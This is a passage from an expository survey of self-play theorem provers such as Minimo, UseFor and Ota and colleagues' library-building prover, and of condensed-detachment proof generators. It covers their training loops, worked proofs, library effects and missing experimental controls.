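1. The network can introduce a variable or go straight to a conclusion. It introduces a natural number n.
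2. It then chooses an equation as the conclusion, which needs two sides of the same type.
3. For the left side, it can use n, 0, a successor, a sum or a product. It picks a sum, which needs two more numbers, and fills them in with n and 0.
4. For the right side, it has the same options and picks n.

The result is "for every n, n + 0 = n". The type rules ensure that even a network choosing at random would produce a well-formed statement every time, but not necessarily a true one. They would also have allowed succ(n) on the right side, which would have made the statement false. Minimo has to test whether a statement is true by trying to prove it, and a failed search doesn't show that the statement is false, since the proof may have been too hard to find.

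### Searching for a proof

The network that writes the statements also guides the search for proofs. It acts as a policy by rating the possible next steps, and it estimates how likely an unfinished proof is to lead to a complete one. The search uses both to grow a tree that starts from the statement to prove, with each branch a possible step. AlphaZero uses a similar search to choose its moves. Each expansion extends the tree from one unfinished proof, and Minimo stops the search if it has not found a proof after 1,000 expansions.

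The original Peano could reason only forward, from known facts to new ones. This was enough for the school algebra that Poesia and Goodman studied, but it made induction awkward. A proof by induction shows that a property holds for 0 and that if it holds for any natural number, it also holds for the next. One had to prove each part separately before starting the main proof. Minimo can also work backward. When the goal is a statement about every natural number, it can use induction to replace the goal with two smaller ones.

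### Learning from failed attempts

A learner that can prove very little has few successes to learn from. Minimo addresses this with hindsight relabelling, which treats a failed proof attempt as a successful proof of whatever the attempt did establish.

Even a false conjecture can lead to a true theorem, as an example from group theory shows. A group is a collection of objects with an operation that combines any two of them, an identity element 1 that changes nothing, and an inverse for each element that takes it back to 1. Suppose the network generates the conjecture that if a·b = 1, then a = b. This is false, since 2 × ½ = 1, so no search will prove it. But along the way the search may derive b·a = 1. The steps up to that point prove that if a·b = 1, then b·a = 1. That theorem and its proof can go into the training data, with any unneeded steps removed.

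Ota and colleagues use a simpler version of the same idea. Whenever their program's stack contains exactly one formula, the moves so far are a proof of that formula. If the program makes the five moves that prove A→A while trying to prove a different formula, it saves them as an example of how to prove A→A. They compare their method to Hindsight Experience Replay, a 2017 reinforcement learning technique in which a robot arm's failed attempt to reach a target is used as an example of how to reach the place where it ended up.

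Minimo uses each relabelled theorem to train the network for both of its tasks, with the statement as an example of something provable and the proof as an example of how to prove it.

### Aiming for problems that are hard but solvable

Minimo needs problems that it can only just solve, because it learns little from trivial ones and usually can't prove the very hard ones. It measures difficulty by how likely the network was to find the proof by following its own ratings. A proof with three steps that the network gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2 has a likelihood of 0.05. A proof with ten steps at 0.5 each has a likelihood of about 0.001. So a proof can count as difficult because the network gave one step a low probability or because the proof has many steps.

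After each round, Minimo labels the least likely 10% of proofs as hard, the next 40% as easy and the remaining 50% as trivial. It then trains the network to write statements that go with a given label, so that it can later ask for hard ones. The whole loop has five steps:

1. Ask the network for 200 statements.
2. Search for a proof of each, with up to 1,000 expansions.
3. Go back through the searches and extract other theorems that they proved.
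4. Sort what Minimo proved into hard, easy and trivial.
5. Train the network on the labelled statements and the proofs, and start again.

In the first round, the network has not yet learned what the labels mean, so its statements are effectively random. The meaning of "hard" changes as the prover improves. A statement that was hard in the first round may be trivial by the fourth, in which case the network should learn to generate different statements.

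The labels are also relative, with no fixed standard of difficulty. If everything in a round were easy, the least likely tenth would still count as hard. The measure also doesn't capture whether a theorem is useful or interesting.

### What happened in training

Poesia and colleagues ran Minimo on propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory. Its network has 8.45 million parameters, which is tiny by the standards of language models. Each run had five rounds of 200 statements, for a total of 1,000 statements and at most a million expansions. The experiments took 288 GPU hours in total, or 12 days on a single GPU.

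As training went on, Minimo proved statements that needed longer proofs, though the growth differed between domains. Proof length is a useful check because, unlike the labels, its scale doesn't change as the network improves. It is still a crude measure, since swapping the sides of an equation counts as one step, just as setting up an induction does.

Without hindsight relabelling, the network collapsed into proposing easy statements, probably because it then learned only from statements that the prover managed to prove as given, which are mostly easy early in training. Relabelling adds theorems that came up deep inside a search, including some that the network would have been unlikely to propose. People usually supply problems of increasing difficulty to a system that learns from human material. Minimo gets a similar progression from theorems it finds during failed proof attempts, at least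 over five rounds.

### Tests on human theorems

A system that sets its own problems could get better at them without getting better at any that people care about. To check for this, Poesia and colleagues tested Minimo on two sets of human-written theorems that it had not trained on. Its success rate rose on both as it practised on its own statements.

One set consists of the Kleene logic problems that Ota and colleagues later used. Its size isn't entirely clear, because Poesia and colleagues report 35 problems in the main text but list 30 in the appendix, two of which are identical.

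The other set consists of ten levels of the Natural Number Game, an online game that teaches people to use Lean by having them prove basic facts about numbers. In the game, addition has two axioms:

- n + 0 = n
- n + succ(m) = succ(n + m)

Some levels follow almost directly from these axioms. To prove succ(n) = n + 1, for example, one writes 1 as succ(0). The second axiom turns n + succ(0) into succ(n + 0), and the first turns that into succ(n).

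A harder level asks for a proof that succ(n) + m = succ(n + m). Unlike in the second axiom, the successor here is on the first number, and no axiom covers that case directly. Minimo proved it by induction. The natural choice is induction on m, because the axioms cover the cases where the second number is 0 or a successor.

For m = 0, the goal is succ(n) + 0 = succ(n + 0). The first axiom reduces both sides to succ(n).

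For the other half, assume that succ(n) + k = succ(n + k) for some number k. The goal is the same equation with succ(k) in place of k:

| Expression | Reason it equals the one above |
|---|---|
| succ(n) + succ(k) | Left side of the goal |
| succ(succ(n) + k) | Second axiom |
| succ(succ(n + k)) | The assumption about k |
| succ(n + succ(k)) | Second axiom, used in reverse |

The last line is the right side of the goal, so the proof is complete.

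This is an impressive result for a network that began with random weights and never saw a human proof. The proof is also unusually well suited to a system without lemmas, because the property to use in the induction is exactly the goal. Many other proofs by induction require first replacing the goal with a more general statement, and finding that statement is much like inventing a lemma.

Poesia and colleagues chose these ten levels because, unlike other levels of the game, they don't need earlier results. In one of those other levels, the player has to prove that n + m = m + n, again by induction on m. After assuming that n + k = k + n, the player can turn n + succ(k) into succ(n + k) and then into succ(k + n). The last step is to turn succ(k + n) into succ(k) + n, which is the theorem above. A player who has already proved that theorem can cite it, but Minimo would have to prove it again,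 with a second induction inside the first. The test therefore shows that self-set practice helps with human theorems close to the axioms, but it leaves out the theorems for which a library would matter most.

### Why the Kleene scores can't be compared directly

Ota and colleagues' program found proofs for 30% of the Kleene problems. The best of the GPT models they tested, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting, solved about 23% when given only the axioms. Minimo's results are not directly comparable with these because the problems are not equally hard in the two systems.

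The theorem that A implies "not A implies B" says that anything follows from a contradiction. Minimo can prove it by assuming A, then assuming "not A", deriving a contradiction, and concluding B. In the system that Ota and colleagues use, a prover has to assemble the whole theorem from the axioms. GPT-5 failed to do so until it received some of the theorems that their program had discovered.

The tests also measured different things. Ota and colleagues counted a problem as solved if their program had come across the theorem while exploring, whereas Minimo was given each problem as a goal and searched for its proof.

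### Longer statements without deeper ones

Poesia and colleagues acknowledge that, because Minimo doesn't store what it proves, its conjectures tend to get longer and not deeper. It is easy to see how this can happen in group theory. The statement 1·a = a is an axiom in many presentations. The statement (1·a)·(1·b) = a·b uses that axiom twice, and one can go on adding factors of the same kind for as long as one likes:

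(1·a)·((1·b)·((1·c)·(1·d))) = a·(b·(c·d))

If the network gives each of these steps a probability of 0.5, the proof of a statement with ten such factors has a likelihood of about 1 in 1,000. Minimo's measure would rate the statement as difficult, though nobody would want it in a library, since proving it only takes the same easy step ten times.

Depth comes from building on earlier results, as in the climb from 0 to 1,024, where each lemma cited the one before. Minimo can't cite the theorems it has proved, so every proof has to start from the axioms and fit within 1,000 expansions. The network may learn to recognise a useful sequence of steps and go through it quickly, which is a kind of memory, but it still has to take each step again. Minimo can therefore reach a long theorem that takes a dozen easy steps, but not a short one whose shortest proof from the axioms takes thousands. So it can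 find harder problems that it can still solve only by making them somewhat longer.

Storage may be only part of the answer. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) notes that conjecturers in self-play with large language models also tend to produce artificially complex theorems that aren't fundamental. That this happens even in models that know a great deal of mathematics before self-play begins suggests that part of the problem is rewarding difficulty itself, which any system can increase by adding clutter.

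### More objects, more possible steps

Poesia and colleagues also acknowledge that the search slows down when there are many possible steps. Peano keeps their number finite, but it grows with each step because later steps can use every new object.

Suppose a proof begins with three objects and one function that takes two arguments. The function can be applied in 9 ways. Each step adds an object, so the number of ways rises to 16, then 25, then 36. Four steps allow 9 × 16 × 25 × 36 = 129,600 sequences, compared with 6,561 if the number of choices had stayed at 9. A real domain has several functions, some of which take three or more arguments. The types exclude many combinations, but the program still has to find the ones that remain.

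Poesia and Goodman had this problem with much easier material. They trained a program on five sections of algebra from the educational website Khan Academy, without letting it store anything. It learned to solve all the problems in the first two sections, whose solutions take up to six steps. In the third section, where a typical problem is x + 5 = 8, solutions take up to nine steps, and the program made no meaningful progress beyond trivial equations. They estimated that a program choosing steps at random would find the shortest solution to x + 1 = 2 about once in a trillion attempts.

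A student solves that equation by subtracting 1 from both sides and simplifying. Simplifying takes several steps in Peano but feels like one to the student, who has practised it before. When Poesia and Goodman let their program turn patterns from its own solutions into new single steps, it eventually solved all five sections. Unlike Minimo's problems, these were written by humans, but the program created the new steps itself.

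Easing one of Minimo's two limits would worsen the other. Storing theorems would give it deeper material to build on, but each one would also add an option to the search, as did the 38 theorems that Ota and colleagues' program stored.

### What people still decided

Minimo trained on no human proofs or problems, but people chose its three areas of mathematics, which were already known to be fruitful, and wrote down axioms that generations of mathematicians had refined. The axioms for arithmetic include addition and multiplication, so Minimo didn't have to discover that these operations are useful.

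People also decided how to write the axioms, which can matter as much as their content. One could write transitivity, for example, as a function that takes three numbers and then two proofs about them. With ten numbers available, a program would have 1,000 combinations to try, most of them useless. Poesia and Goodman's version takes only the two proofs and works out the numbers from those. Both versions allow the same deductions, but theirs is much faster to search. Similarly, their rule that a + b = b + a applies only to sums already in the problem, which stops the program from making up new sums just to swap their terms. Minimo's "forward" and "backward" marks are further human advice on how to search.

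The domain that Poesia and colleagues call "groups" includes the axiom a·b = b·a, which holds for adding numbers but not for every group. With a Rubik's cube, for instance, turning the top and then the front gives a different result from turning the front and then the top. Minimo's theorems in this domain therefore apply only to commutative groups, and some of those it could prove are false for other groups.

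The extra axiom also makes certain theorems much easier. Many textbooks assume only that 1·x = x and that an inverse cancels when it is on the left, and then ask students to prove that it cancels on the right as well. Let y be the inverse of x, so that y·x = 1. If a·b = b·a, then x·y = y·x = 1, and the proof is over in two steps. Without that axiom, one needs a trick. Let z be the inverse of y, so that z·y = 1. Then:

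| Expression | Reason it equals the one above |
|---|---|
| x·y | Start |
| 1·(x·y) | 1 changes nothing |
| (z·y)·(x·y) | z·y = 1 |
| z·((y·x)·y) | Moving brackets |
| z·(1·y) | y·x = 1 |
| z·y | 1 changes nothing |
| 1 | z·y = 1 |

The goal does not contain z, the inverse of an inverse, so a searcher has to come up with it. The searcher also has to lengthen the expression before shortening it, much as in the proof of A→A. Minimo's version of group theory removes the need for this.

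Even with these choices, Minimo is not a library-trained prover. They amount to a page or so of rules for each domain, compared with the hundreds of thousands of entries in Mathlib. But because of them, we can't infer from Minimo's results how a learner would do with axioms that nobody had tuned for search.

### Work that builds on Minimo

Poesia and colleagues released their code, and a single command starts the training loop for any of the three domains, so the experiments are fairly easy to repeat or run for longer. In the most direct extension so far, *Usefulness-Driven Learning of Formal Mathematics*, Kasriel, Lu and colleagues (2025) added a test of whether each theorem helps to prove others and trained the system on the same three domains. Ota and colleagues kept the Kleene problems but built a different prover for a different logic. Neither study replicates the original runs, so it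 remains unclear whether Minimo's proofs would keep getting longer after the fifth round or level off. Both newer systems let the prover reuse theorems it has already proved, and the lack of this feature seems to have held Minimo back.

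## Systems that keep and reuse what they prove

Minimo gets better at finding proofs, but it has no earlier theorems to cite in new ones. Other systems save some of what they work out. An earlier program that learned in Peano saved sequences of steps that had worked. UseFor, which extends Minimo, saves theorems, as does the program that Ota and colleagues trained. Provers built on large language models can also collect lemmas, as in *DreamProver* (2026).

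It is easy to overestimate how much a library helps a learner, because by the time the library is large, the learner has also trained for longer and might have improved anyway. The decisive control is to train the same learner with library growth switched off. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) showed why this matters when they examined two language-model systems, one of them a theorem prover called LEGO-Prover. Both had been reported to gain accuracy from learning a library, but they almost never reused anything in it.

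### Saving steps in school algebra

Poesia and Goodman chose Khan Academy exercises that begin with evaluating expressions such as 10 × (5 − 2) and simplifying ones such as (10 + x) − 5. The exercises then move on to one-step equations, such as x + 5 = 8, and finally two-step equations, such as 3x − 1 = 2. Poesia and Goodman turned the exercises into templates and filled in random numbers, which gave them an endless supply of problems. The learner got problems from all five sections in random order, with no indication of which were easier.

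The program's axioms included a + b = b + a, a + 0 = a, and a rule for subtracting the same number from both sides of an equation. Arithmetic on known numbers counted as a single step. After every 500 problems, the program trained its policy on the solutions it had found.

It also looked for patterns in those solutions. Suppose one solution regroups (x + 3) − 2 as x + (3 − 2) and then substitutes the result into the problem, and another does the same with (x + 9) − 4. By replacing the specific expressions with blanks, the program gets a reusable step that regroups one expression and then substitutes the result into another. Poesia and Goodman call this a tactic, the usual word in proof assistants for a short program that carries out several proof steps.

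Most patterns aren't worth saving, so the program scores each one:

score = (places where it fits) × (number of steps − 1) ÷ (number of blanks)

A two-step tactic that fits in 60 places would have saved 60 steps, because each use replaces two steps with one. If the tactic has two blanks, its score is 60 divided by two, or 30, so tactics that leave a lot to fill in score lower. The program keeps every tactic that scores above a threshold, rewrites its old solutions with the new tactics, and trains its policy on the shorter versions. Later tactics can contain earlier ones.

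This is compression, much like what Wernhard and Zombori did with proofs from set.mm, except that the program compresses its own solutions. People supplied the easy problems it starts with, but once it has solved a few of them, it can extract tactics that help it solve harder ones.

Tactics also slow the growth in the number of possible steps, because a tactic adds only its final result to the problem and not the objects it made along the way.

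### A million times more likely

With tactics, the learner solved all five sections instead of only the first two. By the time it had 18 tactics, it could solve a simple addition equation in three steps. A program choosing at random would find those three steps about once in 800,000 attempts, compared with once in a trillion for the shortest solution from the axioms alone. The tactics added options at each step, but they shortened the solution enough to more than make up for that.

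As a control, this study compared two versions of the program that had the same axioms, problem generators and learning method, but only one could save tactics. Saved tactics therefore accounted for the difference in results, at least for this learning method in this environment.

The environment matters because the same learning method had already solved similar equations without tactics. In that earlier environment, people had built in the assumption that a solver can forget everything except the latest version of the equation. A program choosing at random would solve a one-step equation there about once in 50,000 attempts. People had made the search manageable by designing the problem well. Peano lacked that design, so the learner had to make up for it by developing its own tactics.

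The experiment included no comparison with randomly chosen tactics or with tactics written by a teacher, so it doesn't show how much the scoring rule contributed or whether human tactics would have worked better.

A tactic also does less than a lemma. Each time the program uses a tactic, it carries out all the steps again, so tactics shorten the search but not the full proof. Poesia and Goodman give the example of a tactic that proves n² > 0 for one number after another. A mathematician would notice that this holds for every n other than 0 and state it once as a theorem, but their program could save only the procedure. Its tactics also couldn't include loops or conditions, such as "keep regrouping until x and −x are next to each other".

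### Comparing the learned order with Khan Academy's

Some tactics contain others, so they suggest an order for learning. Poesia and Goodman put problem A before problem B if A's solution depended on only some of the tactics that B's depended on. Many orderings satisfy this rule, so they sampled 100 and counted the swaps of neighbouring problems needed to match each one to the order of the Khan Academy sections. The sampled orderings needed significantly fewer swaps than random ones.

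The match was partial. The equation x + 0 = 2, for instance, belongs to the third section, but it can be solved directly from the axioms, so it can come first in the learned order. Khan Academy also has to group topics that are easy to teach together, a constraint that doesn't apply to a program that only practises.

The agreement suggests that part of the human order comes from the algebra itself, since solving a two-step equation includes solving a one-step equation. But it is weak evidence about human curricula in general, because it covers only five neighbouring sections of a beginners' course, and people chose both the problems and the rules.

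Poesia and Goodman then trained a second learner on problems in the learned order, which the first learner had produced from its own experience. They split the problems into three blocks and added each new block once the learner was solving 90% of the problems it had. The second learner still had to find its own tactics, but it learned significantly faster and reached the two-step equations much earlier. A human library also puts basic results before advanced ones, and a learner could benefit from this order even if it never cited a lemma.

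### Asking whether a theorem is useful

Minimo rewards statements that are hard to prove, and adding clutter is one way to make a statement hard. *Usefulness-Driven Learning of Formal Mathematics* describes UseFor, which adds two tests of usefulness to Minimo's loop of conjecturing and proving. One is whether later proofs reuse a theorem, and the other is whether having the theorem makes proofs more likely.

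An example shows how the second criterion differs from the first. If a proof has ten steps and the network would choose each with probability 0.5, the chance of getting the whole proof right is about 1 in 1,000. If a stored theorem replaces eight of those steps with a single step that has a probability of 0.25, the chance rises to about 1 in 16, which is about 64 times higher.

A theorem can do well on one criterion and badly on the other. Proofs constantly use the fact that everything equals itself, but a prover can usually prove it in one step, so storing it would hardly change the odds of finding a proof. Another theorem might be used in only one proof, but the prover might not find that proof without it. The padded statement (1·a)·(1·b) = a·b from group theory would probably do badly on both criteria.

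UseFor was evaluated by how often proofs used the lemmas (the "intrinsic" measure) and by a large language model's judgment of them (the "extrinsic" measure). The trained system produced many theorems that were useful by both measures.

That suggests a learner can move away from clutter without seeing any human theorems. But the system was trained for something close to reuse, so a high score mainly shows that the training worked. The language model that judged the theorems had been trained on a great deal of human mathematics and may have rated familiar-looking ones higher. Ota and colleagues also point out that a theorem can look useful to a judge without helping anyone prove anything.

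The decisive control would be to run UseFor and Minimo on the same problems with the same budget. Minimo is the natural choice because it has nearly the same loop but no library. Neither measure can replace this comparison, because Minimo reuses no theorems and there is nothing to count.

Vallander (2026), in *Learning the intrinsic value of theorems*, studied the usefulness of theorems separately from how to prove them. A program without a neural network combined theorems at random, starting from axioms, and recorded which ones had helped to derive "beautiful" theorems. Neural networks then learned to recognise the helpful ones, and the program found beautiful theorems more efficiently when the networks guided it. A theorem's usefulness therefore seems partly predictable from its form. The method still relied on human judgment, because Vallander had to define beauty.

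### Keeping the theorems and replacing the network

Ota and colleagues tested whether a program's own theorems help it prove others. Their system uses the two axioms that prove A→A and adds a third, (¬A→¬B)→(B→A), where ¬A means "not A". The program can apply modus ponens only if the top formula on its stack has the form X→Y and the formula below it is X, and it rules out illegal moves in advance.

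Training proceeds in generations, each of which works as follows:

1. Make moves at random, and add every theorem they prove to a pool of goals.
2. Pick a goal from the pool at random and let the network choose up to seven moves towards it.
3. Add any new theorem that comes up along the way to the pool, whether or not it was the goal.
4. Train the network on the moves that led to each theorem.

Steps 2 and 3 run 8,192 times before each round of training, and a generation has 25 rounds, for a total of 204,800 attempts.

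Minimo's network generates conjectures that may be false. This program's goals are all theorems it has already proved, so it never spends time on a false statement. But it can't aim for a new theorem, and finds one only by chance while trying to reprove old ones.

At the end of each generation, the program selects some theorems from the pool and makes each one a new move. It then discards the network and trains a new one, because the old one wasn't built to choose among the new moves. Minimo instead keeps its network and discards its theorems.

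### Which theorems to keep

The program selects theorems in two stages. It first removes any theorem that is a special case of another. For example, replacing A with A→B turns A→A into (A→B)→(A→B), so the program drops the longer formula if it has the shorter one.

It then ranks the remaining theorems by how rarely it can prove them again. If a theorem has been the goal n times and the program succeeded m times, its score is (m + 1)/(n + 2), and the lowest scores come first. The added 1 and 2 prevent hasty conclusions from a few attempts:

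| Times as the goal | Successes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 40 | 0.79 |

Storing a theorem that the program found once but can't reliably find again is meant to save a difficult search. Unlike the scores for Peano's tactics or UseFor's theorems, this score doesn't depend on whether the theorem has ever helped with anything else, so it can be high for a theorem that is hard to find but useless.

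The program added 20 theorems after the first generation, then 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0, for a total of 38. This shrinking schedule was a setting in the experiment, so it doesn't show that the program was running out of useful theorems.

### How far seven moves can go

The limit of seven moves makes it possible to calculate what the library changed. Adding a formula makes the stack one taller, and modus ponens makes it one shorter. A seven-move proof must end with a single formula, so it consists of four additions and three uses of modus ponens. There are five workable ways to order these. With three axioms to choose from for each addition, that gives 5 × 3⁴ = 405 possible proofs, and shorter ones bring the total to 471. Stored theorems add choices:

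| Stored theorems | Possible proofs of up to seven moves |
|---|---|
| 0 | 471 |
| 20 | about 1.4 million |
| 30 | about 6 million |
| 38 | about 14 million |

Many of these possible proofs fail because the formulas don't match, and others prove the same theorem, so the numbers are upper limits. The first generation could therefore never have found more than 471 theorems, however long it trained. Its 204,800 attempts were enough to try every possible proof hundreds of times. By the end of the sixth generation, the program had discovered tens of thousands of theorems, which would have been impossible without the library.

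The library also allows much deeper proofs. A first-generation proof uses axioms at most four times. A second-generation proof can use four stored theorems, each proved with up to four uses of axioms, so it can use axioms up to 16 times when written out in full. This limit quadruples with each generation, reaching 4,096 in the sixth, while each attempt still takes at most seven moves.

### Nine problems out of thirty

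To check that the additional theorems weren't all trivial, Ota and colleagues counted how many of the 30 Kleene problems were among them. The program proved nine (30%), and GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting proved seven (23%). The GPT models received the rules, the axioms and a worked example, and had to answer with a sequence of moves that a checker could run.

A lead of two problems is small, and the comparison was unfair. Each GPT model had one attempt at each problem, while the program made more than 1.2 million attempts over six generations and got credit for anything it happened to prove. However, the program hadn't seen the Kleene problems and wasn't trying to solve them. Ota and colleagues say they do not claim that their method generally outperforms leading language models. They included the GPT scores to show that the problems are hard to prove from these axioms, which is a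 reasonable use of the scores.

The result does show that a learner trained without human theorems can reach some that a textbook author considered worth stating. It would be more informative to know how many of the nine have proofs among the first generation's 471, since those proofs were found without the library.

### Lending the theorems to GPT

The stored theorems also raised the scores of GPT-4o and GPT-5, and Ota and colleagues describe three problems that GPT-5 solved only with this help. One of them is A→(¬A→B), the theorem that anything follows from a contradiction. GPT-5's proof used two of the stored theorems, which we can call T1 and T2:

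- T1: ¬A→(A→B)
- T2: (A→(B→C))→(D→((A→B)→(A→C)))

T1 is almost the goal, with its two conditions in the other order. T2 is axiom 2 with an irrelevant extra condition D in the middle, and few people would think of storing it. Here is one way to put the two together:

| Move | Formula now on top of the stack |
|---|---|
| Add axiom 1 | A→(B→A) |
| Add T1 | ¬A→(A→B) |
| Add T2 | (A→(B→C))→(D→((A→B)→(A→C))) |
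| Modus ponens | D→((¬A→A)→(¬A→B)) |
| Add axiom 2 | (A→(B→C))→((A→B)→(A→C)) |
| Modus ponens | (D→(¬A→A))→(D→(¬A→B)) |
| Modus ponens | A→(¬A→B) |

The last step uses the first line, which becomes A→(¬A→A) when B is ¬A. So D has to be A, and the proof needs the condition that seemed irrelevant.

This proof takes 7 moves with the two theorems and 19 if their own proofs replace them. Ota and colleagues take T2 as evidence that a program can find lemmas whose value people would not see at a glance. That seems right for this case, though T2 helps mostly because these axioms are so awkward to use, and nobody would need it in a system that allows assumptions.

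Across the three problems, GPT-5 used five stored theorems, each of which has a seven-move proof from the axioms alone. In the table, numbers stand for axioms and MP for modus ponens.

| Stored theorem | A proof from the axioms |
|---|---|
| ¬A→(A→B) | 1, 3, 1, MP, 2, MP, MP |
| (A→(B→C))→(D→((A→B)→(A→C))) | 2, 1, 1, MP, 2, MP, MP |
| (A→B)→((C→A)→(C→B)) | 1, 2, 1, MP, 2, MP, MP |
| (¬A→¬(B→(C→B)))→A | 1, 1, MP, 3, 2, MP, MP |
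| ((A→(B→C))→(((A→B)→(A→C))→D))→((A→(B→C))→D) | 2, 1, MP, 2, 2, MP, MP |

So the first generation could have found all of these theorems, which means they don't show any benefit from building a library over several generations. Their proofs are as long as any it could find, probably because of the selection rule, since the longest proofs tend to be the hardest to repeat. A program with no neural network could have listed all 471 proofs in an instant and found the same five theorems among them. It would still have had to choose which theorems to pass on to GPT-5, and nobody knows how well 38 drawn at random from the list would have done.

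### The control that is still missing

The learner has no library in the first generation, and each later generation trains a new network for the same number of attempts. Comparing generations therefore comes close to isolating the library's effect, and the generations with a library do clearly better.

But the learner without a library can't win in this control, because it has run out of possible proofs. Extra training would not help, since the seven-move limit would still hold it to 471. A fairer test would give a learner with no library all six generations' worth of attempts and let it make longer proofs. Fifteen moves are enough to prove A→(¬A→B) from the axioms, by a route that uses the proof of T1 but not T2. There are about 3.1 million possible proofs of up to 15 moves from the three axioms, compared with about 1.4 million of up to seven moves with 20 stored theorems. For a problem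 of this size, the learner without a library would have a harder search but could still succeed.

The gap would widen for deeper theorems. Without a library, each use of an axiom multiplies the number of possible proofs several times, so proofs that use axioms hundreds of times are far out of reach. A library should probably matter most for these proofs, and a run with longer attempts could show where the advantage begins.

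### The same problems under different rules

Minimo's results on the same textbook problems can't stand in for the missing control, because Minimo can make assumptions, which shortens many proofs.

In a proof that assumes H, deriving Y from X and X→Y takes one step. In a system without assumptions, every line must include H as a condition, so the starting points become H→X and H→(X→Y). Deriving H→Y from these takes three steps, adding axiom 2 and then applying modus ponens twice. A second assumption inside the first may triple each of those steps again.

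Definitions also affect how hard a statement is to prove. After its last round of training, Minimo could prove that if "A and B" implies C, then A implies "B implies C". Its rules treat "and" as a basic notion, so it can assume A, assume B, join them and apply the given implication. Ota and colleagues' program defines "and" using implication (→) and falsehood (⊥), so the same statement becomes (((A→(B→⊥))→⊥)→C)→(A→(B→C)), and the program has to build the whole formula from axioms.

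Poesia and colleagues also let Minimo search up to 2,000 expansions for each problem. Isolating the effect of storing theorems would require adding a library to Minimo, or removing the one in Ota and colleagues' program, without changing anything else.

Propositional logic is also an unusually easy setting for testing a prover. A truth table can settle any statement by listing every combination of true and false, which takes only eight rows for a statement with three letters. A standard method can then turn the finished table into a proof from the axioms. Arithmetic has no similar procedure for deciding whether a statement is true, and a prover may have to find the right property for an induction. Ota and colleagues name first-order logic and set theory as next steps, and acknowledge that they have tested only one system of axioms.

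Those subjects would also need definitions. The program can store A→A as a move, but it can't introduce an abbreviation such as "and", so all 38 of its theorems consist of letters, arrows and ⊥.

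## Listing theorems from axioms without a learner

Listing short proofs in order would have found the five stored theorems that helped GPT-5. Two studies from 2026 do this on a much larger scale, starting from the same three axioms. Wernhard generated tens of millions of results and counted how many set.mm theorems were among them. Gromov and Evdokimov (2026), in *Direct cognition problem*, generated about 17,000 and picked out ten that other proofs could reuse. Both programs build proofs by fixed rules, without a target theorem.

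### Condensed detachment

Condensed detachment, which the Irish logician Carew Meredith introduced in the 1950s, combines modus ponens with unification. It substitutes for the variables in two formulas only as much as needed to make one formula match the "if" part of the other. This gives the most general conclusion, of which any other conclusion from the same two formulas is a special case.

For example, we can apply axiom 2, (A→(B→C))→((A→B)→(A→C)), to axiom 1, which we write as P→(Q→P) to keep the letters apart. The first part of axiom 2 matches axiom 1 if A is P, B is Q and C is P, so the conclusion is (P→Q)→(P→P). Applying that result to axiom 1 gives P→P, which is A→A with a different letter.

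If D stands for condensed detachment, the whole proof of A→A can be written as D(D(2,1),1). This notation omits the formulas because a computer can work them out from the pattern. A program can therefore list theorems by generating every pattern of Ds and axiom numbers, smallest first, and computing what each one proves.

Some patterns prove nothing. For example, axiom 3, (¬A→¬B)→(B→A), applies only to an implication whose second part can be a negation. The second part of all three axioms is an implication, so D(3,1), D(3,2) and D(3,3) fail. Any larger pattern that contains one of these also fails, so the program can skip it.

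### How quickly the list grows

Wernhard's generator, SGCD, works through the patterns level by level. In the simplest scheme, a pattern's level is the number of Ds it contains, and the program makes each new pattern by joining two it has already stored.

| Number of Ds | Possible patterns | Patterns that prove something | Different theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
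| 2 | 54 | 24 | 18 |
| 3 | 405 | 132 | 60 |
| 5 | 30,618 | 4,628 | 516 |
| 7 | 2,814,669 | 198,617 | 5,282 |

The first four rows total 471 patterns, the same 471 that limited the first generation of Ota and colleagues' program. Wernhard counts only 165 that prove anything, and these prove at most 87 different theorems. The figure for Ota and colleagues' system may differ slightly, because they define "not" in terms of falsity and Wernhard treats it as a basic symbol.

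A complete list soon becomes unmanageable. For example, xamidi's *pmGenerator* compiled a list from these axioms that takes up 8.4 gigabytes for patterns of up to 16 Ds, even after removing theorems that are special cases of others. The last round of removals alone took about 110,000 hours of processor-core time. Each extra D more than triples the list's size, and with 19 Ds and less filtering it takes up 481 gigabytes.

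That may not be far enough to reach many theorems people care about. For 299 theorems from set.mm, the smallest proofs SGCD found have a median of 22 Ds, while human proofs of the same theorems have a median of 2,491 once every lemma is expanded. Part of the difference comes from converting the human proofs to this format. People also probably reached many of these theorems through general results they had stored for other purposes, which lengthens a proof only when its lemmas are expanded.

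SGCD therefore gives up completeness. It keeps a limited number of results to build on, giving priority to those with short formulas. It can also define levels differently, so that each new proof combines an earlier result with an axiom or with part of that result's own proof. If repeated parts count only once, each level adds a single step, and the program reaches long proofs much sooner.

Wernhard and Bibel developed this scheme in *Investigations into Proof Structures* (2023) while studying a proof that the logician Jan Łukasiewicz found in 1936 and Meredith later shortened. In a few seconds, SGCD found a shorter proof of the same theorem than any person or program had found before. So although the generator has no training data, its search method draws partly on the work of two expert human provers.

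### How much of it people recorded

Wernhard's test set contains 1,374 theorems from the main part of set.mm whose proofs need only the three axioms and the definitions of symbols such as "and". Wernhard expanded the definitions so that only → and ¬ remained. More than half of the theorems were originally rules of the form "from X and Y, conclude Z", and Wernhard rewrote each as a single statement, X→(Y→Z).

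Seven runs of SGCD, each limited to a few hours on ordinary hardware, found 554 of the theorems, or 40%. Together, the two largest runs found 544 of these and produced about 52 million proofs, so roughly one result in 100,000 matched a theorem in the test set. The exact ratio means little, because it depends on when the program stops and the two runs share some results, but people have clearly recorded very little of what can be proved from the axioms.

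They have also recorded theorems that the generator misses. One of them, syl21anc, has 10,581 citations in the main part of set.mm. It states that if A implies B, A implies C and A implies D, and if B, C and D together imply E, then A implies E. With "and" expanded, it becomes:

(A→B)→((A→C)→((A→D)→((¬(¬(B→¬C)→¬D)→E)→(A→E))))

A generator that prefers short formulas is unlikely to keep this one, though it is a common, routine step for someone who can write "and". Here a human definition affects which theorems look worth storing, and SGCD cannot introduce such a definition.

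### Lemmas from the generator's own proofs

Wernhard finds lemmas without any human proofs, by compressing the ones that SGCD has just generated:

1. Generate a base set of between about 6,000 and 160,000 proofs.
2. Find the subproofs that occur in more than one place, and store each of them once.
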